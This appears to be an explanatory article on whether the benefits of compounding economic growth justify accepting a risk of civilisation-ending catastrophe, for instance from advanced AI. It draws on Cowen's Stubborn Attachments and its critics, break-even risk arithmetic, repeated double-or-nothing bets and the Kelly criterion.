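# Whether long-run growth justifies a transition that could end civilisation

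## The choice and its basic arithmetic

The trade-off between economic growth and existential risk is a problem in economics and moral philosophy about how large a chance of ending civilisation a society should accept for the sake of growth. The society can stay on a slower path or make a transition, a one-time move to a new technology or economic order that promises faster growth or better lives but may also end civilisation. Most formal models since 2020 take advanced artificial intelligence as their example, but other technologies raise the same problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on when to start using AI systems far more capable than people, gives biotechnology and geoengineering as parallel cases, since each might make the world permanently safer but might also cause a catastrophe on the way.

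### Compounding

If growth is worth taking risks for, it is because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 1% a year multiplies its income by 2.7 over a century, while one that grows by 2% a year multiplies it by 7.2. Hardly anyone would notice the extra percentage point in a single year, but it makes the faster economy 2.7 times as rich as the slower one after a century and about seven times as rich after two.

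The United States has come close to the 2% case. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), by the economist Charles Jones, puts its income per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), a nearly 17-fold rise at a remarkably steady rate. At 1% a year, income would have reached less than $13,000. Such growth is not guaranteed. On Jones's figures, living standards in Western Europe and the United States took about 1,800 years to double, from the year 1 to 1820. The economist Tyler Cowen uses the size of these long-run differences to argue that putting growth first is morally right.

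### Slumps, wars and endings

Compounding also explains why most disasters matter less in the long run than they do at the time. In the Great Depression, US income per person fell by nearly 20% in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. An economy that loses a fifth of its income and then grows at 2% a year recovers in about 11 years. At the same growth rate, recovery from a war that halves income takes 35 years. The deaths are permanent, and if growth merely resumes at its old rate, every later generation is poorer than it would have been, but later generations still exist and their incomes keep rising.

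If a catastrophe kills everyone, there is no recovery, and all income and everything else of value in every later year is lost. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between endurable risks, which victims can recover from or learn to cope with, and terminal risks, which annihilate or permanently cripple them.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* also includes any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development, so a stunted civilisation could qualify even if its people had lives worth living. The narrower definition suits the arithmetic better because it allows a calculation to put the value of the future after a catastrophe at zero. Greaves notes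 in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early.

### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time. Take a hazard rate of 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is 99%, and the chance of getting through 40 such years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, which is about 67%. For small yearly risks the product is almost exactly an exponential, and this gives the survival formula:

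S = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T))

Here S is the probability that civilisation survives to year T, and h₁, h₂, … are the yearly hazard rates, which add up to the cumulative risk. In the example, the cumulative risk is 40 × 0.01 = 0.40, so S is exp(−0.40) ≈ 0.67. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives these figures for a society that accepts a 1% annual hazard in exchange for 40 years of very fast growth.

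Cumulative risk is the sum of the yearly risks, and the chance of catastrophe is lower than that sum. A cumulative risk of 0.40 means a 33% chance, and a cumulative risk of 1 means a 63% chance. Survival depends only on the sum, so a century at 0.1% a year carries the same risk as a decade at 1% a year.

Over an unlimited future, if the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. The chance stays above zero only if the hazard shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay finite. For example, if the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the yearly hazards add up to 0.5 over all time, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is 61%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the formula only to human-caused dangers. For natural ones, they cite an estimate of less than one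 in 870,000 a year, or less than one in 8,700 over a century.

### The break-even rule

Most of this literature compares a gamble with a safer course by their expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of something worth 100 and a 10% chance of nothing has an expected value of 90.

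Let V0 be the value of the future if the society never makes the transition, and V1 its value after a transition that succeeds. The transition ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the value of the future is then zero. Going ahead has an expected value of

(1 − p) × V1 + p × 0 = (1 − p) × V1

and holding back has an expected value of V0. Going ahead is the better choice when (1 − p) × V1 is larger than V0, which means when

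p < 1 − V0/V1

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two choices are equally good. Jones reaches the same cutoff by comparing total welfare with and without the new technology.

If a successful transition doubles the value of the future, V0/V1 is one half and the break-even risk is 50%. If it raises that value by a tenth, V0/V1 is 1/1.1 and the break-even risk is about 9%. For small gains, the break-even risk roughly equals the gain, so a 1% improvement justifies a risk of just under 1%. The break-even risk approaches 100% as the gain grows, and a future ten times as good would justify a 90% chance of losing everything.

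When the danger is spread over several years, the survival formula gives p. A 1% annual risk over forty years leaves a 67% chance of survival, so the future afterwards must be worth about 1.5 times V0 for the gamble to break even.

Jones gives an example in which the value of the future doubles. The same number of people are born every year, and each lives for a fixed span at a constant level of well-being. Doubling that span doubles the number of people alive at any time, and therefore total welfare. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double the span.

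Many people would balk at that, and Jones concedes they may be right. In an expected-value calculation, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds in both cases. Many people still instinctively feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and anyone who follows that instinct will set the acceptable risk below the break-even figure.

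The formula's value of zero for a catastrophe is also an assumption. With that value, the break-even risk is 50% if success would double the value of the future. It rises to 67% if the catastrophe leaves survivors and half of V0 remains, and falls to 33% if the catastrophe leads to a world of suffering as far below zero as V0 is above it.

### What goes into V0 and V1

The rule is hard to dispute for anyone who accepts expected value. Nearly all the disagreement is about how to measure the two futures, and the choice of measure can move the answer from well over one half to a fraction of a percent.

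The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is zero, every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however rich people become. The calculation also needs a value for being alive relative to the value of consuming more. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption per person.

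The table uses these ingredients to compare welfare in the hundredth year alone for the two economies described at the start, one growing at 1% and the other at 2%. Consumption today is set to 1. The two lower rows use Jones's figure of six for the value of a year of life.

| Curvature of utility | Welfare in year 100 at 1% growth | Welfare in year 100 at 2% growth | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
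| γ = 0 (in proportion to income) | 2.70 | 7.24 | 63% |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 7.00 | 7.98 | 12% |
| γ = 2 (with a ceiling) | 6.63 | 6.86 | 3% |

The incomes are the same in all three rows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk under AI, likewise finds very little tolerance for risk once curvature exceeds 1, no matter how much growth accelerates.

Adding up welfare over many years requires a discount rate, which sets how much less weight later welfare gets than present welfare. At 2% a year, welfare a century from now counts about 14% as much as the same welfare today. At 0.1%, it counts about 90% as much. The discount rate does not affect the break-even risk if the transition raises welfare by the same proportion in every year, but it has a large effect if the gain is temporary. Suppose that a transition doubles welfare for 50 years, after which the slower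 path catches up. The break-even risk is about 39% with a discount rate of 2%, but less than 5% with a rate of 0.1%, because at the lower rate most of the welfare at risk comes after those 50 years.

Extinction risk has a similar effect on the sum, because welfare in a future year is weighted by the chance that humanity survives until then. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives the effective discount rate for a whole population's welfare as the individual death rate plus the extinction hazard, minus the birth rate. A higher extinction hazard therefore lowers the calculated value of the future.

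The slower path may be less safe than it has looked so far. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from making a change, such as developing or launching something new. Bostrom drew this distinction and called the second kind "step risk"; the philosopher Toby Ord later used "transition risk". *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the two terms, illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without any effort to deflect them, a large one is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could. The total risk of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in their slides of January 2025, give as examples of transition risk a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

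In the break-even rule, p is the transition risk, while state risk lowers V0. If the slower path carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a successful transition would remove this danger and change nothing else, then V0 is 80% of V1. A transition risk of up to 20% is then worth taking even with no gain in income. If the 20% danger persists after the transition, it reduces V0 and V1 in the same proportion and does not affect the break-even risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of their paper, object that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe.

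The rule also compares going ahead now only with never going ahead, but a society can usually wait. Suppose V0 is 100 and V1 is 200, and the transition risk is 10% today but would fall to 5% after ten years of safety work. Going ahead now is worth 180, compared with 100 for never going ahead. Waiting is worth 190, minus the benefits lost during the delay and the expected loss from ten more years of state risk. If those losses total less than 10, the society should wait, even though today's risk is a fifth of the break-even figure. Jones leaves delay out of his model but says it may be the best course while the risk can still fall.

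The break-even risk also depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, V0 and V1 include only the welfare of people who exist or who will exist whatever the society chooses. Those people will die in any case, so extinction would deprive them only of the rest of their lives, and a technology that might greatly extend those lives can justify a high risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reasons from this view and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too. The break-even risk then depends on how much of the total welfare the transition improves. A larger population does not by itself change the risk, because it scales V0 and V1 equally. If people now alive account for a thousandth of all the welfare at stake, a transition that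 doubles their welfare and does nothing for anyone later raises the total by 0.1%. The break-even risk for that transition is 50% on the person-affecting view and about 0.1% on the impersonal one.

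## The case for putting compounding growth first

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that a society should hold stubbornly to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Most of the book is about growth. He summarised his case for growth in *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), a Cato Unbound essay that opened an online debate with three critics.

### Choosing the Crusonia plant

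Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists have long doubted that anyone can weigh the gains against the losses. Cowen looks for a comparison where this doubt hardly matters. He argues that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, as life in Denmark today is far better than it was in 1930. If that is right, choices that lead from the poorer society to the richer one are good. The gap has to be large, though. In *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), an interview by the research director of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cowen gives the example of a standard of living three to five times higher.

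Cowen explains which choices produce gaps of that size with an image from the Chicago economist Frank Knight, who imagined the Crusonia plant, a crop that grows larger every season from its own seed. The name comes from *Robinson Crusoe*, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth*. The Crusonia plant will in time yield more than a short-lived plant, however lovely the latter may be. Cowen therefore advises, "when in doubt, choose the Crusonia plant," a rule included in sive.rs' *Stubborn Attachments*, a collection of passages from the book. The nearest real equivalent is a well-run modern economy, because people seldom lose good ideas and each generation builds on the last.

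GDP is a poor measure of the benefits of growth, since it leaves out much of what makes life good. Cowen uses "Wealth Plus" instead, which adds leisure, household work and environmental amenities to the output GDP counts. A policy that raised GDP by exhausting workers or poisoning rivers could therefore lower Wealth Plus.

Cowen gives future well-being roughly the same weight as present well-being. A review in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* works through his example, in which a discount rate of 5% a year makes one life today count for as much as 39 billion lives in 500 years. Cowen finds this absurd. He sees no reason why distance in time should make a person's welfare matter less when distance in space does not. He still discounts money, because people can invest it at a profit.

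With so little discounting, small differences in growth matter a great deal. In Cowen's main example, which Cafe Hayek (2018) quotes from the book, the United States grows one percentage point more slowly in every year from 1870 to 1990 and ends up no richer than Mexico was in 1990. He also calculates that a country that adds two percentage points to its growth rate will, after 55.5 years, have three times the income it would otherwise have had. His real-world example is South Korea, which was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s.

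A permanently higher growth rate will eventually beat any one-off gain. Suppose one policy raises income by 10% at once and leaves growth at 2% a year, while another only lifts growth to 2.1%. Incomes are higher under the first policy for 97 years, but after 500 years they are nearly 50% higher under the second. Someone who expects a long future and does not discount welfare would choose the second policy, while someone who discounts welfare at 5% a year would choose the first.

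Cowen holds that rights limit the pursuit of growth, so some acts, such as torturing innocent people, are wrong even if they would speed it up. He calls these rights "absolute" in his essay and "semi-absolute" in the book. *Book notes*, mbkamdar's summary of a 2017 draft, records an exception in which a person might have to kill one baby if aliens would otherwise destroy the Earth. Cowen does not list the rights, so he leaves open whether a society may expose its members to a risk of death for the sake of growth.

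### A faster rate or a higher level

The comparison between the two policies shows how much depends on whether a reform permanently raises the growth rate or only raises the level of income. In *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it*, a review for Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner guesses that about 99% of growth initiatives raise the level of GDP without changing its long-run growth rate. In his view, science and technology set a global potential for income per person, and each country reaches some fraction of it. Good reforms might take North Korea from 10% of potential to the 60% or so that South Korea has reached. The country would grow very fast for a while, then level off. Raising the potential itself takes breakthroughs in basic science and technology, which are much harder to produce.

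Noah Smith, an economist who reviewed the book on his blog Noahpinion, makes the same point about tax. In standard models, cutting the top rate from 40% to 25% would raise GDP once, and growth would then continue at its previous rate. Models of the kind associated with the economist Paul Romer are an exception. In them, a richer economy pays for more research, which produces more ideas, which make the economy richer still. If the world works like that, anything that raises GDP today has enormous benefits later. Smith doubts that it does, and he does not believe the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands because GDP happened to be a little higher there.

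The distinction also changes how much risk a society should accept. The table shows the break-even risk for welfare in a single later year. It uses the earlier example of an economy growing at 1% a year, with logarithmic utility and a year of life worth six years' consumption.

| Improvement | Year 100 | Year 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 10% higher, growth still 1% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Growth of 2% instead of 1% | 12% | 31% |

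The acceptable risk for a one-off gain is small and shrinks as people get richer, whereas the acceptable risk for a faster growth rate gets larger and larger, provided the extra growth lasts for centuries. An advocate who describes a one-off gain as faster growth will therefore overstate the acceptable risk many times over.

Cowen's own evidence often concerns levels of prosperity rather than growth rates. He says in the interview that places which prospered several hundred years ago still tend to do better, and mentions a paper in which a region's success in the year 500 helps to predict its success now. This shows that gains can last for centuries, but not that they compound. He also guesses that new technology contributed only about one percentage point of recent world growth of more than 4% a year, and that most of the rest came from better management and institutions. Sumner considers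 much of that catch-up growth. Cowen expects growth to come in spurts, each following a major technology such as fossil-fuelled machinery and then fading.

Smith also worries that nobody knows how to raise the long-run rate on purpose. He asks what an administrator in fifteenth-century Ming China should have done to start an industrial revolution, and says the answer is unclear even with hindsight. Cowen accepts most of this, but he would still choose a policy with a 2% chance of being the right one over alternatives with a 1% chance each, without much confidence in the choice. That is sensible when a mistake would lose a little money, but much less reassuring when the policy might end civilisation, because an unforeseen effect could then outweigh all the others.

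### Reviewers' objections

Robin Hanson, an economist who has known Cowen for twenty years, agrees with Cowen's main claims but thinks the argument would persuade few people who don't already agree. In "Stubborn Attachments", published on Overcoming Bias, he observes that most people act as though they care little about the distant future, and that such preferences can be consistent. He also questions whether a bigger economy would make individuals richer. If future technology let populations grow much faster, total output could rise sharply without a similar rise in output per person.

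Hanson's sharpest complaint is that Cowen has made it too easy to avoid objections. Cowen doesn't list the rights he invokes, and his Wealth Plus includes any good thing a critic might accuse growth of damaging. He also claims only that there is some chance growth can continue forever. Hanson thinks this makes for bad policy, because a society that stakes everything on a tiny chance of eternal growth will almost certainly look back on it as a huge mistake.

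Cowen had partly answered this last objection in the interview. He does not claim to refute the view that progress will go into reverse. He supposes for illustration that it has a 37% chance of being true, which leaves progress a 63% chance, and progress still dominates the expected value. This answers a pessimist who puts the odds near even, but Hanson was talking about eternal growth, which is far less likely than progress for a few more centuries. The argument is safer if it does not assume eternal growth, because Cowen needs only a period long enough for compounding to produce large differences. His figure of 55.5 years for a threefold gap shows that this need not be very long.

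Hanson also asks what Cowen would do. He suggests that serious concern for future people might mean abolishing taxes on bequests, giving members of Congress twenty-year terms, or letting investment funds reinvest their returns until they own most of the world's assets. More provocatively, he adds presidents for life and the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Cowen replied on Twitter that he had already endorsed much of the list, that there was plenty of evidence against presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies. In that reply, he did not say what people would have to accept in exchange for faster growth, which could include a risk of catastrophe.

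Sumner disputes the value of growth. He argues that people get used to what they have, and that once basic needs are met, doubling income might raise utility by only 1% or 2%. If he is right, Cowen's tripling of income would raise utility by roughly 2% to 3%, and the break-even risk would be about the same. He also points out that Cowen moves from a zero discount rate on future *utility* to a zero discount rate on future *consumption*. The two differ because an extra $100 means much less to a rich descendant than to a poorer ancestor, even if both matter equally.

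Cowen replies that happiness surveys understate the benefits of wealth. Kenyans report high satisfaction with their health care because they have adjusted to a lower standard, and surveys leave out the people who died because they lacked medicine. He is also a pluralist, who values creativity, discovery and beauty as well as happiness. In his essay he concedes that a utilitarian has only "modest" reasons to want more wealth beyond a certain level of comfort, but says the pluralist's reasons are much stronger. Pluralism may save the case for growth, but it also makes extinction a greater loss and the break-even risk harder to calculate, since nobody has a scale for these other values.

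### What "sustainable" covers

Wiblin asked Cowen why he focused on raising the growth rate rather than on ensuring that growth never fell to zero. Cowen replied that his rule was to maximise the rate of *sustainable* growth. Growth that is about to end isn't sustainable, so "you're maximizing across both of those dimensions". He added that fast growth and sustainability usually go together. For example, a poor society is easier to conquer, and cleaner air makes workers more productive.

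Earlier drafts of Cowen's book covered existential risk at much greater length. He cut most of that material after the judge Richard Posner and others published books on the subject. He had not changed his mind, but he thought growth was the more neglected topic. The published book still includes figures on collapse, from a database of sixty civilisations. The average civilisation lasted 402.6 years, and the average since the fall of Rome has been 304.5 years. People survived those collapses and built new civilisations, so the figures are weak evidence about a catastrophe that leaves nobody to rebuild.

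Without that material, the argument depends heavily on the word "sustainable", which the *Regulation* review criticises Cowen for leaving largely undefined. Read strictly, the word would allow only growth that carried no chance of catastrophe, and no path would qualify because even a stagnant world faces some danger. Read more loosely, it means that growth and survival both count, but then a planner needs to know how much of one to give up for the other.

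If income grows at 2% a year on a safe path, and at 3% on a dangerous path with a 0.5% chance of extinction every year, a civilisation on the dangerous path has only an 8% chance of surviving 500 years. Its expected income in that year is still nearly 11 times that of the safe path, because it would be so rich if it survived. If welfare is logarithmic in income, with the same value of life as before, the dangerous path is worth only about a tenth as much as the safe one in that year. Both calculations account for growth and survival, so the phrase "sustainable growth" does not settle which to use.

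In the 2017 draft, Cowen allows discounting for risk, as distinct from discounting for time alone, but adds that a higher sustainable growth rate makes the future less risky. This is plausible for better government or cleaner energy, but for a dangerous new technology it assumes what has to be shown. Smith considers a small probability that industry will make the Earth permanently uninhabitable. In that case, people would have done better to remain subsistence farmers for many thousands of years than to enjoy a few centuries of affluence. He treats the chance that growth policies will backfire as a kind of discount rate, and as a reason not to sacrifice the present completely for the future.

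### The exchange on Cato Unbound

Cowen had to face the conflict directly in the January 2019 debate that followed his essay. The three respondents were Joshua Kim of Dartmouth University, the University of Chicago philosopher Agnes Callard, and Eli Dourado, an entrepreneur formerly at the Mercatus Center, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

Kim accepted the arithmetic of compounding but was willing to give up some growth for better-funded community colleges and a $15 minimum wage. He asked why policy should make his grandchildren richer still when they would be much richer than he was anyway. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim supposed. For specific policies, Cowen referred him to his other writing.

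Callard thought the book moved from the radical premise that future people count fully to the tame conclusion that, since nobody can foresee what will help them, the best anyone can do is keep things roughly as they are. Cowen protested that he wanted much less public spending on the old and much more on the young. His argument for this in the book rests partly on the claim that a new life makes up, in utility terms, for some of the value of a lost one. He supports the claim by noting that losing a civilisation is less tragic if another can take its place. Callard rejected the inference, saying that it may be good that another person or civilisation comes along afterwards, but a new child does not substitute for a dead one. Cowen replied that without some way of comparing lives, nobody could rank social outcomes. Callard disagreed, since a society can ask how much medical care it owes each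 person without pricing anyone's life.

Dourado, who admired the book most, raised the hardest case. In a post on Cato Unbound he imagined an action with a 50% chance of instantly tripling the world's wealth and a 50% chance of destroying civilisation. In expected terms this is a 50% gain. He assumed Cowen would refuse it, but also that Cowen could not refuse every gamble with a bad worst case, because growth would then be nearly impossible. The theory needed some degree of social risk aversion, and Dourado suggested two ways to build it in:

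- Use minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, for any gamble that could annihilate civilisation, and be neutral about risk everywhere else.
- Write uncertainty into Wealth Plus itself, much as economists do with utility functions, and choose a coefficient that sets how strongly society dislikes risk.

Minimax fails if every option, including doing nothing, carries some chance of annihilation. The worst outcome is then always the same, so the rule treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as an even chance. The second method distinguishes between them, but someone has to choose the coefficient of risk aversion, and Dourado asked Cowen how to do so. Diminishing returns alone produce some aversion. If value rises in proportion to wealth, a gamble to triple wealth breaks even at a 67% risk of destruction, so it is worth taking at even odds. With logarithmic utility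 and the usual six-to-one value of life, the break-even risk is about 15%, so an even chance of destruction is far too high.

Dourado then asked whether the existence of aliens should change how much risk society accepts. If civilisations are rare, losing this one is a greater loss. If the universe is full of them, and one can partly make up for another, he thought society should move towards neutrality about risk. He mentioned 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that some people thought might be artificial, and the possibility of an infinite universe. His conclusion doesn't follow for someone who simply adds up welfare, because the same alien welfare would be added to both sides of the choice and the break-even risk on Earth would not change. Someone who is averse to risk in the *total* welfare of the universe would have a reason to accept more risk on Earth, because humanity would be a small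 part of that total. For anyone who shares Callard's view, a thriving civilisation elsewhere would not replace the people who had died here.

In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, Cowen says that good institutions are the best recipe for both growth and stability, so a broad range of improvements involve no conflict between the two. He admits that conflicts will still arise, especially in thought experiments, and that his book offers no solution to them. He does not believe in maximising the expected value of civilisation. He thinks extinction deserves special weight, and he would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on the whole galaxy at odds of 51 to 49.

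If value itself doubles, diminishing returns cannot explain that refusal. The bet has an expected value of 1.02 times the present galaxy, so Cowen departs from expected value by refusing it. The departure could be small, because treating the loss as just over 4% worse than its ordinary value would be enough to make someone refuse. Refusing the same bet at 90 to 10 would require treating the loss as more than nine times worse, and at 99 to 1, more than 99 times worse. Cowen's answer shows that he gives extinction extra weight, but not how much, and the size of that weight would decide most realistic cases. Separately, repeating such bets makes ruin nearly certain.

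It also fits a little awkwardly with his reply to the pessimists, where he accepted that a 63% chance of progress outweighs a 37% chance of decline. The two can be reconciled, because if decline is coming anyway, a growth policy wastes some effort, whereas losing the galaxy bet destroys something that would otherwise have survived. But then Cowen's expected-value argument for growth is strongest when growth does not itself add to the danger.

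### How far the argument reaches

Cowen's case holds against Dourado's challenge for policies that speed up growth without raising the risk of extinction, though reviewers may still dispute how large and lasting the benefit is. Better institutions are the obvious example, and basic research in safe fields is another. Assessing such policies does not require an estimate of the break-even risk, because they do not put civilisation at greater risk in exchange for growth.

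The argument also fits ordinary risks fairly well. The growth policies that Dourado recommended later in the debate included a lower safety standard for new technologies, on the grounds that planes, trains and cars might never have arrived under today's rules. After a fatal crash, engineers study the wreck and the industry continues, but that precedent does not apply to a technology whose first serious accident could kill everyone.

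When faster growth adds to the risk of extinction, compounding counts only as part of V1 in the break-even rule. Giving full weight to future welfare also makes extinction a greater loss, so it helps the case for growth less than it first appears to. Cowen accepted this in a later talk, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*. He said that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and that his model works best for people who, like him, expect civilisation to last a more modest time.

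Cowen also told Dourado that his arguments apply best within the range of outcomes that current growth trajectories could produce. A transition that breaks with those trajectories falls outside that range. Cowen has been wary of one such change, genetic engineering that could redesign human personalities. When Wiblin asked about it, Cowen compared it to an event possibly more important than nuclear weapons. He said that if the present course is acceptable by past standards, "probably we should be more worried than cheering."

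## What happens when such gambles are repeated

Three years after telling Dourado that he would refuse to bet the galaxy at 51 to 49, Cowen offered a similar bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, a utilitarian who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and made money to give it away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

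Bankman-Fried first stipulated that the two Earths would have to be in universes that never interact. Otherwise, people from the first might eventually have settled the second, and a copy would not double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was genuine, but he agreed to take it as stated. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would gamble humanity into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead. He never said yes outright, but he named no point at which he would stop.

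The exchange came up again in Bankman-Fried's fraud case. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reposts a remark by the judge, who called him a man willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on Earth. The judge added that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. That is a separate fault, because a gambler who is right about the odds may still have no right to the money he bets.

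Each round multiplies expected value by 1.02, so the game passes the break-even test every time. After ten rounds, expected value is up by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840.

Both figures are correct because a very rare, very large result can raise an average. If 840 civilisations each play ten rounds, about one survives, with 1,024 Earths, and the others vanish. The average is 1.22 Earths per civilisation, but none ends up with close to that number. A lower risk per round only delays extinction if the gambles continue. If each doubling carried a 1% risk, 37% of civilisations would survive 100 rounds, but only about one in 23,000 would survive 1,000.

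There is also no best time to stop, because one more round always raises expected value. Someone who cares only about expected value therefore always has a reason to play again, even though playing forever means losing everything with probability one.

Cowen compared the game to the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although three-quarters of players win 4 units or less. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, traces the classic answer to Daniel Bernoulli in about 1730. Bernoulli valued money by its logarithm, which makes the game worth only 4 units to a player who owns nothing else.

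This works for money, but the paradox returns if the prizes are large enough for utility itself to double each time. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces that observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. Cowen's bet has this problem because he stipulated that the second Earth really would double the value at stake.

### Staking only a part

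Gamblers with favourable odds can avoid ruin by betting less than everything they have. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how much less. He imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. If the gambler bets all his capital every time, he maximises his expected capital but eventually goes broke.

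Suppose he stakes a fraction f instead. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series, the share of wins settles at q and the share of losses at p, so the logarithm of his capital grows per bet by

G = q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f)

This is also the expected logarithm of what one unit of capital becomes in a single bet, so the Kelly criterion is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. G is highest where its slope is zero:

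q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), which gives f = q − p = 2q − 1

For the 51–49 bet, f is 2%. For bets at other odds, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) gives the stake as the edge divided by the odds. Dourado's tripling bet has an edge of 50% and pays two to one, so a Kelly gambler would stake 25% of his wealth on it.

The table shows how different stakes affect wealth over 1,000 rounds of the 51–49 bet, starting from 1. A typical run has 510 wins and 490 losses.

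| Share of wealth staked each round | Expected wealth | Wealth after a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 100% | about 400 million | 0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but above about 4% the typical gambler loses money on a bet that is in his favour.

A Kelly gambler never stakes everything unless he is certain to win. As the fraction f of his wealth that he stakes approaches 1, log(1 − f), the logarithm of the share he keeps if he loses, falls without limit, and no prize can make up for that. But Kelly said his theory requires that the gambler be able to reinvest his profits and vary the size of his bets. In Kelly's example, a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest should maximise his expected winnings.

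Civilisation can reinvest its gains, but often it cannot choose how much to stake. A government might try a dangerous technology in one city first, but if a failure there would spread everywhere, the trial still risks the whole world. The only options are then to stake nothing (f = 0) or everything (f = 1). Someone who applied the Kelly criterion to the total value of civilisation would have to stake nothing even if the risk were one in a trillion, because any chance of losing everything makes the expected logarithm minus infinity. If holding back also carried some risk of losing everything, the expected logarithm would be minus infinity either way, and the criterion could not rank the options.

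The logarithmic utility in the earlier break-even tables has no such effect, because it applies to the consumption of living people, and extinction counts as zero rather than minus infinity.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that a long run of bets does not change what it is rational to want. He recalls in *Risk and Uncertainty* that he offered some lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused, but said he would accept 100 such tosses, which would give him a more than 99% chance of coming out ahead.

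Samuelson proved that this answer is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series might lead to. Such a person would refuse the hundredth toss if he could. The ninety-ninth would then be the last toss to consider, and he would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. By the same reasoning, someone who would accept a round of Cowen's game however many Earths there were must accept any finite number of rounds, so Bankman-Fried was consistent on this point. Anyone who would play once but not ten times needs some reason why the bet gets worse as the number of Earths grows.

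Samuelson warned that his theorem does not cover people who would accept the single toss if they were richer. Ross (1999) went further and showed that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

That defence helps the lunch colleague more than it helps Bankman-Fried. The colleague could lose forty tosses and still come out ahead, but in Cowen's game one loss ends the game. Samuelson also argued that people reduce risk by subdividing it rather than by adding more. An insurer that covers twice as many ships also doubles its possible losses. Each owner becomes safer only if more owners share those losses, and civilisation has no one with whom to share the risk of its own extinction.

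Samuelson objected to Kelly that maximising the logarithm of wealth is one taste for risk among many. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he grants that someone who maximises the logarithm will almost certainly end up richer than someone with different tastes. But he argues that the other person's choice is not a mistake, because that person may care more about the rare runs in which the log maximiser ends up behind. Kelly had already conceded part of this, writing that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

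Ziemba, who defends the Kelly criterion, agrees that it maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and that no number of bets is large enough to guarantee success. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with a 14% edge. Starting from $1,000, the median run ended with about $17,000, 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting money, and the worst ended with $18.

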